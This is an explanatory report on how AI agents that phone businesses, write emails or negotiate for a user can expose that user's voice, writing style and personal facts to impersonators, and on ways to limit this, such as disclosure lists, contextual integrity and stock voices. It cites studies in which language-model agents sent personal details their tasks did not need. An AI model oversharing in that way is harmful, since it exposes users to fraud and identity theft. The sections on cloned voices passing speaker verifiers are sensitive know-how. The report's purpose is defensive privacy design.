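# Keeping AI agents from exposing a user's voice, writing style and personal details to impersonators

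## What an assistant's calls and messages give an impersonator

AI assistants have begun to deal with other people on their users' behalf. A user describes an errand, and the assistant phones the business, writes the email or negotiates the price, then reports back. Software that chooses its own steps toward a goal is called an AI agent. The person, business, website or other agent it deals with is called the counterparty.

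Each exchange may leave the other party with impersonation material, meaning anything that could help a stranger pass as the user. It may be recorded speech, which voice-cloning software can use to imitate the speaker, a sample of the user's writing, or a personal fact such as a date of birth. A human secretary gives away facts too, but an AI assistant, unlike a secretary, may speak in the user's voice, write in the user's style and have access to the user's whole mailbox during a call. That access makes the assistant useful, but it also gives the assistant personal details that it could leak. Berrick (2025), in *Minding Mindful Machines*, observes that agents may be most valuable for tasks that involve highly sensitive data, such as managing someone's email, calendar or investments.

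Phone calls are the newest way for assistants to contact others on a user's behalf. In 2018, Google introduced Duplex, which held spoken conversations with local businesses. Google has now built the same capabilities into Tasks, the part of its Gemini assistant that runs errands, according to Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*, reported on November 17 that Tasks, previously limited to paying subscribers, had become free in six countries and could phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases. The new features start in the United States, according to Google's announcement (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Meta's assistant Muse calls US businesses for subscribers who pay at least $20 a month, according to Keverenge (2026),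 in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*. The article also lists Grok Bot, which phones businesses and consenting individuals; Anthropic's Claude, which calls through third-party connectors; and a service from the startup Instinct.

### Three errands

A hypothetical user, Maria, asks her assistant to phone her dentist and move a check-up, email her landlord about a broken boiler, and bargain with a stranger selling a used bicycle online.

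The dentist's receptionist has to find the right patient, so the assistant gives Maria's name and, when the receptionist asks, her date of birth. If the assistant speaks in a clone of Maria's voice, the call also gives the practice a usable likeness of it. A stock voice, meaning a synthetic voice that many users share and that imitates none of them, reveals nothing about how she sounds. Some assistants also let the user take over mid-call, which puts the user's real voice on a line that someone may be recording.

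The email to the landlord can expose Maria's writing style, though not her voice. If the assistant has learned to write from her sent mail, the email will have her greeting, sign-off, punctuation and way of complaining. The landlord also learns which days she will be home to let a plumber in. He already knows her address and probably has her lease, so he may learn very little from the email, but it still leaves another copy of those details in his mailbox.

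Of the people the assistant contacts, the bicycle seller needs the least information, just an offer and a collection time, but he could easily get the most. To bargain the price down, the assistant might explain that Maria is between paychecks, that she needs the bicycle for a new job across town, or that she can collect it only before she flies out on Friday. The seller is a stranger, and he may have his own agent writing his messages, in which case Maria's reasons go into that agent's logs too.

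### Who keeps it

By Monday evening, the counterparties hold some copies of the calls and messages. The dental practice may record its phone line, the landlord's email provider stores the message, and the marketplace stores the chat. Maria's own side keeps records too. *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026) reports, citing Google's support document, that Gemini's Call for Me feature on Pixel phones saves a full transcript and recording in the user's call history. The Singapore company behind CALL-E, an add-on that makes calls for other companies' assistants, keeps a record of each call from plan to result, according to *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (AI Rudder, 2026).

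Such records let the user check what the assistant did, since it can mishear a time and report a booking that nobody made. But a transcript is also much handier to steal than a conversation, because it is searchable and stored next to the user's name.

Berrick also describes data collection that users seldom see. An agent that works in a browser may take screenshots of the user's window to fill a shopping cart, and those images can reveal intimate details. Agents may also collect action logs and records of how the user interacts with them. All of this data is stored somewhere, even though none of it is sent to the dentist or the landlord.

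Human contractors may also hear what a user tells an assistant. In September 2026, Meta was testing an arrangement in which contractors quietly handled some of the calls that users placed through its Muse assistant, according to Reuters' *Meta Testing a 'Human Concierge' For Its New Personal AI Agent, Muse* (2026). *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Meta had switched the option on for half of its employees, who could opt out, and that some of them warned that sensitive information could accidentally reach the call-center contractors. A Meta spokesperson answered that the test was meant to shape privacy protections before any public release, which would come with "proper disclosures". The trial was among staff, so it isn't evidence of what happens to the public's calls, but it does show that information known to an assistant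 can reach a contractor without the user doing anything different.

Someone could also steal the material later by breaking into a system that stores it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 67,456 complaints about personal data breaches in 2025, with $1.3 billion in losses, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Even if the dentist is honest and careful, Maria's risk still depends on how many places hold the material and how long each one keeps it.

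### What an impersonator does with it

A cloned voice works best on someone who loves the person it imitates. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, received in May. A man said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, but her daughter had been at work the whole time. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) reports that in November the US Federal Trade Commission warned about cloned voices of loved ones.

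To judge how much a recording of Maria's call would help a scammer, we can measure uplift, which is how much better an impersonator does with the agent's output than with public material alone. Arshad cites tests by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of speech were enough to make a clone that matched the speaker at 85%. That figure measures similarity, not the share of relatives who would believe the clone. Scammers can take samples that long from videos people post on Instagram or TikTok. Her dentist's recordings would therefore add very little if Maria posts videos every week, but they could be the only sample a stranger can get if she has never put her voice online.

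Writing samples help an impersonator with a different target, the colleague or employee who acts on email. The FBI calls this crime business email compromise, and it cost complainants just over $3 billion in 2025. In describing how AI is used in it, the FBI refers to chat generators that quickly produce official-sounding emails from a supposed chief executive. Such generic corporate prose requires no sample of anyone's personal style. Worrying about style therefore assumes that a message that sounds like Maria would get past a colleague who would have questioned a bland one. That is plausible, but a message that mentions her broken boiler might work just as well without imitating her style.

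Arshad recounts a 2024 case in which a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with fake colleagues. The worker first suspected phishing but dropped the suspicion because the people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues he knew.

Impersonators can also use personal facts to pass identity checks. Many institutions still rely on knowledge-based authentication, which means asking for things that only the right person should know, such as a date of birth or a previous address. Maria's bank may ask for her date of birth, but her dentist has asked for it too and now has it on file and perhaps in a call recording. Each time she shares such a fact, even for a legitimate reason, it becomes slightly less secret, and she can't change it after a leak as she could a password. Phone companies face the same problem. In a SIM swap,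 a criminal persuades a mobile provider to move the victim's phone service to a device the criminal controls, and then receives the victim's calls and texts, including any security codes. The FBI counted 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025, with $17.4 million in losses, and describes the persuasion involved as "unsophisticated".

### Posing as the user's agent

An impersonator could claim to be Maria's assistant instead of Maria herself, which requires much less. The impersonator doesn't have to imitate her writing or clone her voice, since a real assistant may well speak in an unrelated synthetic voice. Flat intonation or an odd pause might give away a fake Maria, but a receptionist roughly expects them from a machine. The impersonator mostly needs her name and enough detail about an errand to sound as though she had assigned it, for example, that she has a check-up on Thursday and wants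 to move it.

People who receive calls from genuine assistants learn what to expect from one. Oberoi (2026), in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, reports that Call for Me opens by introducing itself as an AI assistant calling on the user's behalf. This introduction is honest and helps the people called, but a fraudulent caller can recite the same sentence. CALL-E introduces itself as a voice agent by default and lets the user change the wording. AI Rudder describes a check that stops calls from posing as the FBI or the 911 emergency line, but it doesn't describe one that stops them from posing as a private person's assistant. That check would be much harder to build, because the software would have to verify whose assistant it really was.

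For now, most of these calls go to businesses, but that may change. *Forget booking restaurant reservations* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports signs in unreleased code that Gemini could later phone friends and family to pass on messages or ask simple questions, with a way for people to opt out. Google may never release this feature. If it does, and Maria's mother gets used to a machine calling with news of her daughter, an impersonator could target her with a fake assistant as well as a cloned voice.

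Anyone building an agent needs different defenses against the two kinds of impersonation. A stock voice protects Maria against cloning but not against a fake assistant. Guarding against a fake assistant requires limiting who learns the details of her errands and giving the person called a way to check who sent the caller.

### How it gets out

An assistant sometimes volunteers personal details that nobody asked for, because they were in the calendar and seemed helpful. For example, it might tell the bicycle seller that Maria flies out on Friday, when arranging the pickup requires only a time and a place. The standard remedy is data minimization, which means using and disclosing only the personal data that the task needs.

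In other cases the counterparty asks and the assistant answers. The receptionist's request for a date of birth is routine, and the assistant couldn't complete the errand if it refused. It should refuse the same request from the bicycle seller, whatever reason he gives, since that reason may be a pretext. The theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. It holds that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. Patients give dentists their dates of birth so that the practice can identify and treat them, but people buying secondhand bicycles aren't normally expected to give theirs.

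The hardest leak to notice is one that builds up over several conversations. Suppose Maria's assistant tells the dentist her date of birth, the landlord which days she is home, and the seller roughly where she lives and when she can collect. Each disclosure is defensible, but someone who combined them would have a fair start on answering a bank's security questions and a good idea of when her apartment is empty. That person might be a thief with data from several breaches, or a single counterparty who patiently asks for one harmless detail per conversation. The second approach is a form of reconnaissance, which means collecting details about a person before trying to impersonate or deceive them. Data minimization and contextual integrity can both miss this if the agent applies them to each message separately. To catch it, the agent or the system around it has to remember what it has already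 disclosed and to whom.

Approval screens have a similar gap. Call for Me shows the user what it will share before it dials, and CALL-E waits for the user to approve the plan. Both steps can stop the assistant from volunteering details it shouldn't, but the user can't foresee every question a receptionist will ask during the call.

### What the fraud figures cover

The FBI's 2025 annual report was the first to report losses from AI-related scams separately, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted in April. IC3 received 22,364 AI-related complaints, about 2% of the year's total, with losses of $893,346,472, about 4% of the year's total. The crimes closest to Maria's problem make up a small part of the AI-related total.

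| Crime type (FBI, 2025) | All complaints | All losses | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | $186 million | 460 | $1.6 million |
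| SIM swap | 971 | $17.4 million | 14 | $13,082 |
| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | 22,364 | $893 million |

Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the AI-related losses. The FBI's examples of it are fake celebrity endorsements and mass-produced chat, which have little to do with impersonating a private individual. Calls of the kind used in the Del Mastro case, which the FBI classifies as "distress" scams under confidence fraud, cost victims a little over $5 million. The shares are rough because the FBI's breakdown by crime type adds up to only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints and $799 million of the losses.

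A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to artificial intelligence, so the count includes victims who only suspect a deepfake and misses those who never realized that a voice was cloned. The FBI concedes that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. Surveys suggest that the complaints also miss a lot of fraud of all kinds. In a survey that Arshad cites, Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, and that 12% of the scams people reported involved AI or a deepfake.

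The FBI's figures include no data linking frauds to what an AI assistant said or wrote. IC3 sorts complaints by type of crime, and its categories don't show where the impersonator got the voice, writing or date of birth. There is no known link to an assistant in the Del Mastro and Arup cases either. The lack of a link is weak evidence that the danger is small, because victims seldom learn where the caller's material came from, and assistants that phone businesses became widely available only in the autumn of 2026, after the year covered by the FBI's figures.

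## Deciding which personal details a task needs

Without limits, an agent tends to send more personal details than its task requires. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three language models 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office or emailing a manager to ask for a day off. Between 81% and 88% of the models' calls to outside services contained at least one personal detail that the task didn't need. In the day-off email, all three mentioned "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs". An instruction to protect privacy, with examples, lowered the share to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. These models are now old, but Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, found the same tendency in four much newer ones.

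Before Maria's assistant dials, someone has to decide what it may reveal. A builder can write that decision down as a disclosure list, which covers one errand and one counterparty. To draw up the list, the builder lists what the agent can access, states the errand's purpose, sorts the details into classes, replaces some of them with less revealing ones, and sets how long to keep the record.

### The legal rule

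European law already requires data minimization. Under Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. The UK's version has the same wording, and the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, applies it to agents in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a larger report. The ICO says organizations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". They have to define the purpose before they can work out which data the agent needs, and the ICO warns against purposes broad enough to cover anything the agent might do. It suggests choosing carefully which databases the agent can open, masking personal details, and having the agent ask a person before it reads them. The organization stays responsible for the data however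 independently the agent acts.

The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much an agent should be able to access. Some want users to choose upfront what it may access, and to widen that access once the agent has proved reliable. Others would allow more access from the start, because context helps an agent perform better. The ICO doesn't settle which technical measures will work, but its reading clearly covers what an agent accesses as well as what it discloses. If Maria's assistant searches her whole mailbox to move a check-up, the company behind it has probably processed more than the purpose needs, even if the assistant shares none of it with the dentist.

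### What the agent can reach, and what for

The inventory should list sources as well as facts, because the same fact can come from a harmless source or a revealing one. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 55 invented tasks. In one, an agent booking a ride needs the arrival terminal. It can ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page, or open the user's private travel account, which also shows passport and payment details. On average, five open-weight models opened the confidential source in 30% of runs when either alternative would have been enough, and in 45% when the user couldn't answer. A general instruction to protect privacy lowered the 30% rate by about one percentage point, labels stating how intrusive each source was lowered it by seven, and the two together lowered it by 15. It therefore seems worth noting in the inventory how intrusive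 each source is. For the check-up, Maria's assistant needs her calendar and the practice's phone number, but not her mailbox, where a search for the dentist's name might also turn up insurance letters.

A useful statement of purpose is narrow enough to exclude some personal details. "Handle Maria's dental care" would justify almost anything in her medical file, whereas "move Thursday's check-up to an afternoon in the next three weeks" justifies her name, the existing appointment and her free afternoons.

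A detail's sensitivity alone is a poor guide to whether a task needs it. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants affordable glucose test strips from Amazon and whose emails reveal type 2 diabetes, a divorce and an income of $1,000 a month. The paper classes the diabetes as relevant, since it determines the product, and the divorce and income as irrelevant. Income may bear on what is "affordable", but the agent can use it to set a price limit without typing it anywhere. Similarly, Maria's assistant may use her Friday flight to choose a collection time without telling the bicycle seller that she is leaving. The disclosure list governs what leaves the agent, so the agent can privately use a detail that it never shares.

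### The four classes

The class "give" covers details the errand can't start without. "Give if asked" covers details the counterparty may legitimately need but might manage without. "Ask the user first" covers details that could help but that the user might reasonably refuse to share. Everything else falls under "never", including anything nobody thought to list. For Maria's three errands, the result might look like this.

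| Detail | Dentist (move a check-up) | Landlord (broken boiler) | Seller (used bicycle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Give | Give | Give first name only |
| Times that suit her | Give | Give | Give |
| Date of birth | Give if asked | Never | Never |
| Phone number | Give if asked | Give if asked | Ask Maria first |
| Home address | Give if asked | Give | Never |
| Health, beyond the check-up | Ask Maria first | Never | Never |
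| Pay, new job, Friday's flight | Never | Never | Never |

"Give if asked" makes sense for a phone call because the agent can wait to see which details the receptionist asks for. The receptionist may find Maria by her name and appointment time and never ask for her date of birth. Fu and Fu use only three classes (keep, ask and hide) because their software checks requests that an agent sends to another company's system in a single message.

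Fu and Fu's software checks three things about each detail: where it came from, whether the task warrants it, and whether this recipient should have it. The software is more likely to allow a phone number that Maria typed into her request than one the agent copied from her profile. Fu and Fu tried the method on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. On the ordinary tasks, unprotected models sent 84% of the details that they should have withheld or checked with the user. The method cut that to 9%. Disclosure rose most when the researchers switched off the recipient check, so a list based only on the task, without regard to the recipient, would lose much of the benefit.

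Forms need particular care. Fu and Fu cite Shayesteh and Wilson's finding that 36.9% of 2,344 specifications for tools in OpenAI's GPT ecosystem had at least one loosely constrained free-text field, such as "notes" or "context". An agent can put almost anything in such a field without causing an error or failing the errand, so nobody notices the extra details. Li and Xu's software treats optional fields as unnecessary by default and deletes personal details from them. Maria's assistant can likewise leave every optional box empty unless her list has an entry for it. A compulsory box isn't necessarily needed either, since the company that wants the data decides which boxes to make compulsory. Li and Xu's software flags a tool as suspicious if its specification marks every field as strictly necessary.

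Asking the user first is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) had 300 people write a message, such as an update to colleagues, and then compare it with an agent's draft that contained sensitive details. Almost half preferred the agent's draft or liked both equally. The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in the participants' own drafts, and would have risen to between 38.4% and 55.0% if they had sent the versions they chose, depending on how ties are counted.

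The participants judged the harm themselves after the researchers had listed each sensitive detail separately and named its recipient, so they could evidently recognize a problem when someone pointed it out. An assistant that asks Maria "May I tell the dentist about your new medication?" may therefore get a more considered answer than one that asks her to approve a whole email, though the study didn't test such questions.

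Too many questions would tire Maria, and Fu and Fu's software referred about a fifth of all details to the user. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues argue that conventional permission models don't suit agents and propose automating the decisions based on the factors that influence people's choices. That would spare Maria some interruptions, but it would occasionally disclose a detail she would have refused to share.

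### Contextual integrity on the dentist's call

A builder still needs a way to decide which recipient should have which detail. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered one in 2004 with the theory of contextual integrity, which compares a flow of information with the norms of its setting using five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition of transfer (the terms on which it is shared).

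On the call with the dentist, Maria's assistant gives the practice her date of birth. Maria is the subject, the assistant is the sender, the practice is the recipient, and the date of birth is the type of information. The condition is that the practice will use it to identify and treat her, and keep it confidential. Patients expect all this, so sharing the date is appropriate.

Changing a single parameter can spoil it:

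- **Subject:** the assistant gives her sister's date of birth, which it found in the calendar.
- **Sender:** a marketplace that once checked Maria's age passes her date of birth to the dentist.
- **Recipient:** the bicycle seller gets the date of birth.
- **Type:** the practice gets her salary.
- **Condition:** the practice wants the date for a marketing list.

Norms aren't enough to decide every case because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, people differ in what they want to keep private. Some patients would mention a new medication to a receptionist, while others would tell only the dentist. Details like this belong under "ask the user first".

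### Answers to identity checks

Contextual integrity correctly allows sharing Maria's date of birth on the dentist's call, as far as that call is concerned. But the test covers only the flow of information to the dentist, not the risk that the same fact might also let someone into her bank account.

If a thief steals the practice's recording and recites the date to a bank, those later flows do violate medical confidentiality and other norms under the theory. But thieves don't follow norms, and by then the assistant can't intervene. It could have acted only at the first disclosure, which was proper.

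Answers to identity checks therefore need a separate class, with a rule that overrides the other four. It would contain birth dates, current and past addresses, a mother's maiden name, the name of a first school or pet, and the last digits of a card. The agent should never volunteer these details. It may give one when asked if the other party already has it on file and the agent placed the call, to a number it has reason to trust. The disclosure may then add a copy to a call recording, but it doesn't give the detail to a new party. A dentist registering Maria for the first time would be a new party, so the agent should ask Maria first.

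Current standards support treating such facts with suspicion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the identity rules that federal agencies follow. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the fourth revision of SP 800-63, forbid using knowledge-based authentication to verify identity. A companion volume, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, also bars services from prompting people to use security questions, such as the name of a first pet, when they choose passwords. *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, NIST's commentary on the previous revision, explains that the answers are often "private but not secret" and that people reuse them from site to site. Services also often have to store the answers in readable form, because a customer may answer "Central High" one year and "Central High School" the next.

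The ban applies only to treating knowledge of personal details as proof that an applicant is who they claim to be. That proof takes something like a code sent to a phone or a comparison of faces. NIST still recommends collecting a name, date of birth and address to work out which person the applicant claims to be, and requires services to check the details they collect against reliable records. It also lets identity services use knowledge-based questions as part of fraud management. The guidelines don't bind Maria's bank, which may go on asking for her previous address for years.

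Institutions that drop such questions often replace them with one-time codes, which an agent may be able to read if it has access to Maria's texts or email. These codes belong under "never", whoever asks. If an errand can't proceed without one, the agent should hand the errand back to Maria.

### Less revealing substitutes

A task may need only part of a personal detail. Li and Xu's software can remove a detail, generalize it, substitute another value or truncate it. In their example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital. An agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and street address, which suggests a diagnosis, when "New York, NY" would return the same forecast.

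Each unneeded detail's score is its sensitivity, from 1 to 4, multiplied by a factor that rises as the recipient becomes less trustworthy, from 0.2 for software on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. The hospital's name scores 4 and its street and ZIP code score 3 each, for a total of 10, while sending only the city scores 0. Rewriting 307 calls by three models cut the total score by 81% to 92% and left every call usable.

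Maria's assistant can make similar swaps. To buy wine, it can often confirm that she is over 18 without giving her birth date. For receipts, it can give an alias email address that forwards to her real one and that she can switch off later. Using a different alias for each company also makes it harder to match the companies' records about her. For the bicycle seller, the assistant can give a masked phone number, which works the same way for calls, and arrange to meet at a station instead of her home.

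Some substitutes backfire, however. A form may accept an invented email address, but the user won't receive the confirmation. Companies often use the last four digits of a card number to check who is calling, so sharing only those digits can still help an impersonator.

How much can one leave out altogether? Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured this for the messages people send to chatbots. Each sensitive phrase in a message can stay, become vaguer ("New York" to "a city in the U.S.") or disappear behind a placeholder. If $x$ is the message and $a$ is the choice made for each phrase, the aim is

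$$\max_{a}\ \mathrm{Priv}(\tau(x;a)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Util}(\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{F}(\tau(x;a)))) \ge \gamma$$

Here $\tau$ makes the changes, $\mathcal{F}$ is the chatbot, and $\mathcal{R}$ puts the original details back into its answer. The formula gives the most private version whose answer still meets the minimum quality $\gamma$.

The search first finds phrases that can't be made vaguer or removed without spoiling the answer, and leaves them unchanged. It then starts from the most heavily censored version and restores details one step at a time until the answer passes. It chooses which version to try next using a small model trained to judge which of two versions reveals less. That model agreed with human raters 71% of the time, and 89% of the time when the raters largely agreed with each other.

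Zhou and colleagues ran the search with nine chatbots on 533 messages, 315 from real conversations and the rest from medical and legal exam questions. In the conversations, GPT-5 needed only 5.7% of the sensitive phrases as written. Another 8.6% could be made vaguer, and the remaining 85.7% could be removed. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed 69.7% intact. On the exam questions, 98% could be removed for GPT-4.1, but the researchers had kept only questions that every model already answered reliably.

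They then asked the models to predict, without any search, which details each message could omit or blur. The models mostly disclosed more than necessary, and they tended to blur details even where deleting them would have worked. Blurring also protects details less well than deletion. Two other models tried to guess the original details and recovered 5.6% to 14.9% of the blurred ones, depending on the source of the messages, compared with 2.7% to 7.7% of the deleted ones.

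The method roughly carries over to phone calls, but the percentages don't, because a receptionist can't work with placeholders. A builder can rehearse a common errand with every personal detail withheld, then add back only the details the errand fails without. This should give a shorter list than asking the model which details are needed.

### Five errands, one company

Suppose a department store has Maria's name and phone number from her loyalty account, and her assistant deals with the store five times in a year.

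| Month | Errand | What the store learns |
|---|---|---|
| March | Have a lamp delivered | Her current address |
| May | Claim on a kettle's warranty | Her previous address, where the kettle went |
| July | Use a birthday voucher | The day and month of her birth |
| September | Order wine | The year of her birth |
| November | Send her mother a gift | Her mother's surname |

By December the store has her full date of birth, two addresses and what may be her mother's maiden name. Someone who stole that file could answer many of the questions a bank might ask a caller. Yet all five errands could have passed if each was checked separately.

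Li and Xu name this threat, but their score only adds up the details in a single call. They acknowledge that a name and an illness together reveal more than either does alone. The problem is also familiar outside AI, and NIST requires identity services to assess whether data that isn't personal could identify someone when combined.

A running record for each counterparty would catch this accumulation. The assistant notes the date, errand and type of detail for each disclosure, and before the next one it checks what the new detail would add. Suppose it must consult Maria before giving any company a third identity-check answer. The two addresses the store receives in May reach that limit. In July the assistant asks Maria whether to give her birthday in return for the voucher, and she says no. In September it tells the store that she is over 18 without giving her birth year. In November it asks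 her again, and she has the gift sent to her own address and takes it to her mother, so the two addresses are still the only identity-check answers the store holds at the end of the year. The limit of two is arbitrary, and a builder might count a full date of birth more heavily than an old address.

The record should include errand details too. In Fu and Fu's tests on ordinary tasks, sorting let through only 2% of the most serious details it should have stopped, such as medical and financial ones, but 55% of the least serious, such as preferences and schedules. Those priorities are sensible for a single message, but a fake assistant needs small facts like these.

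The record is incomplete. Maria may have given the store her birthday at the till years ago, so the assistant should begin with whatever her account already shows. Two shops with the same owner will also appear as separate companies unless someone links them. The record can't stop a thief from combining files from several companies, but when one of them reports a breach, Maria can use the record to see which companies have her date of birth.

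It also makes it harder to decide how long to keep things. Maria needs the recording or transcript of the dentist's call until she knows that the new appointment is right, and the assistant can delete it after the check-up. The running record has to last much longer, because a date of birth never changes. To keep the record from becoming a convenient dossier, the assistant should store "date of birth, dentist, March" but not the actual date of birth. Fu and Fu's log similarly records where each detail appeared in the request, the evidence about it and the decision. The assistant can't delete the dentist's own copy, though UK and EU law gives Maria a right to request erasure, with exceptions.

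### When too little information stops an errand

Some of those the ICO consulted object that agents can't do much without enough data, and Fu and Fu's results partly support this. When given only a privacy instruction, with no list of the details a task needed, the models they tested disclosed very little but completed only about 75% of ordinary tasks, compared with 97% when unprotected.

Sorting the details one by one brought task completion back to 97%, assuming the user approved every request. Completion was still 93% when a simulated user refused them all. On 123 tasks from AgentDAM, a privacy test for web agents, the software lowered completion only from 96.7% to 93.5%.

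Withholding irrelevant personal details can even help an agent do its task. Roh and colleagues ran shopping agents 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay, and removing such details from the request beforehand raised success by up to 17.9%. That figure is the best case, but an improvement is plausible, because an agent that searches for "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" will probably get worse results than one that searches for "glucose test strips".

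These experiments involved websites and software, and none measured how often a receptionist gives up on a caller who won't answer. Even so, withholding too much is easier to fix than sharing too much. If the receptionist needs a date of birth that the assistant left out, she asks for it and the call runs a few seconds longer, but nobody can take back a date of birth that was shared unnecessarily. This favors starting with little and adding more on request, provided someone is there to ask. A web form may just reject the booking, and then Maria has to step in.

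The argument is weaker when the other party doesn't know what to ask. Article 5(1)(c) requires data to be adequate as well as limited, and a pharmacist who isn't told about an allergy may supply the wrong medicine. When an agent is ordering medicine, the allergy therefore belongs under "give", however sensitive it is.

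## Choosing the voice an agent speaks in

A disclosure list controls which facts Maria's assistant gives the dentist, but the practice's recording of the call also captures the assistant's voice. If that voice is a copy of Maria's, the recording contains a sample that an impersonator can use, even if the assistant discloses only what the list allows. A stock voice removes this problem, and there is rarely a good reason to use anything else for calls to businesses. The case for that default rests on how little speech is needed to clone a voice and how often a clone passes for the real speaker.

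### How software copies a voice

Cloning software usually has two main parts. An encoder turns a recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that describes how the speaker sounds regardless of what they say. A synthesizer uses that embedding to turn new text into speech in a matching voice. In a variant called voice conversion, someone speaks the new words, and the software replaces that person's voice with the target's.

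Earlier voice-cloning systems needed hours of the target's speech. Many current ones have already learned from many speakers and need only a short sample of a new one. *LJ-SPOOF* (Subramani, Ali and Malik, 2026) says open-source systems need 5 to 10 seconds. It mentions this figure in passing and didn't test it, but the figure is consistent with measurements in *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 open models samples of different lengths. The clones' resemblance to the speaker rose steeply until the sample reached roughly 8 to 12 seconds, after which the gains shrank. Some of the stronger models kept improving, so a long recording is still more useful to an impersonator than a short one.

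Voice-cloning software is fairly easy to get. Arshad cites a March 2025 Consumer Reports assessment in which four of six popular products let researchers copy a voice from public audio. The researchers only had to tick a box stating that they had the legal right to do so.

### How software checks a voice

Some institutions identify callers by speaker verification, which scores whether two recordings come from the same person. Gerstner (2026), in *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, describes the usual procedure. A customer enrolls by giving a sample, and an encoder turns it into an embedding, or voiceprint. When someone later calls and claims to be that customer, the encoder processes the new recording too, and the software compares the results. A common measure is cosine similarity,

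$$s = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1 \rVert \, \lVert e_2 \rVert}$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two embeddings. The software accepts the caller if $s$ reaches a set threshold. A low threshold admits more impostors, while a high one turns away more genuine customers, who may have a cold or a bad line. Researchers often compare systems by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two mistakes are equally common.

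Each verifier needs its own threshold, and scores from different verifiers aren't comparable. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) used thresholds of 0.65, 0.73 and 0.75 for three widely used verifiers. McAfee's 85% match for a voice cloned from three seconds of audio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the passing score.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They then tested the clones on a voice verifier whose threshold should admit only one human impostor in 10,000. Clones from the three systems passed 43%, 56% and 83% of the time. Their average similarity scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, close to the 0.6 to 0.8 typical of two genuine recordings of the same person.

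The abstract refers to "commercial speaker verification systems", but the verifier was a research model called ECAPA-TDNN, so these rates don't describe any particular bank. Twenty minutes is also far more speech than an assistant produces in one call.

Gerstner got more reassuring results from a different verifier, TitaNet. On online deepfakes of 58 celebrities and politicians, its average AUC was 0.91, meaning a randomly chosen genuine recording outscored a randomly chosen fake about 91% of the time. On clones of 46 people, made from recordings of video calls, the figure was 0.98. ECAPA-TDNN scored only 0.79 on the celebrity recordings, so the choice of verifier probably explains part of the difference. The threshold may explain more of it. Hong and colleagues set theirs to keep out other people, and a clone can pass that threshold while still scoring lower than the real customer. A bank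 could catch more clones by raising the threshold, but it would also reject more of its own customers.

A bank could also add a detector that looks for signs of synthesis. The best detector that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the three systems used to train it, but 24.84% on speech from eight other systems. Background noise raised the 0.83% rate to 16.24%, though training on noisy speech brought that down to 2.55%. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on clones from their 18 models. The median equal error rate ranged from below 1% for the easiest model to detect to 41% for the hardest, where 50% is no better than chance. A bank that relies on voice alone therefore depends on the impostor using a cloner its detector can recognize.

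### What listeners notice

People are not much better at telling a cloned voice from a real one. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, asked participants whether two recordings came from the same person. When one was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, participants said they came from the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single recording was real or AI-generated, participants recognized the AI-generated ones only about 60% of the time.

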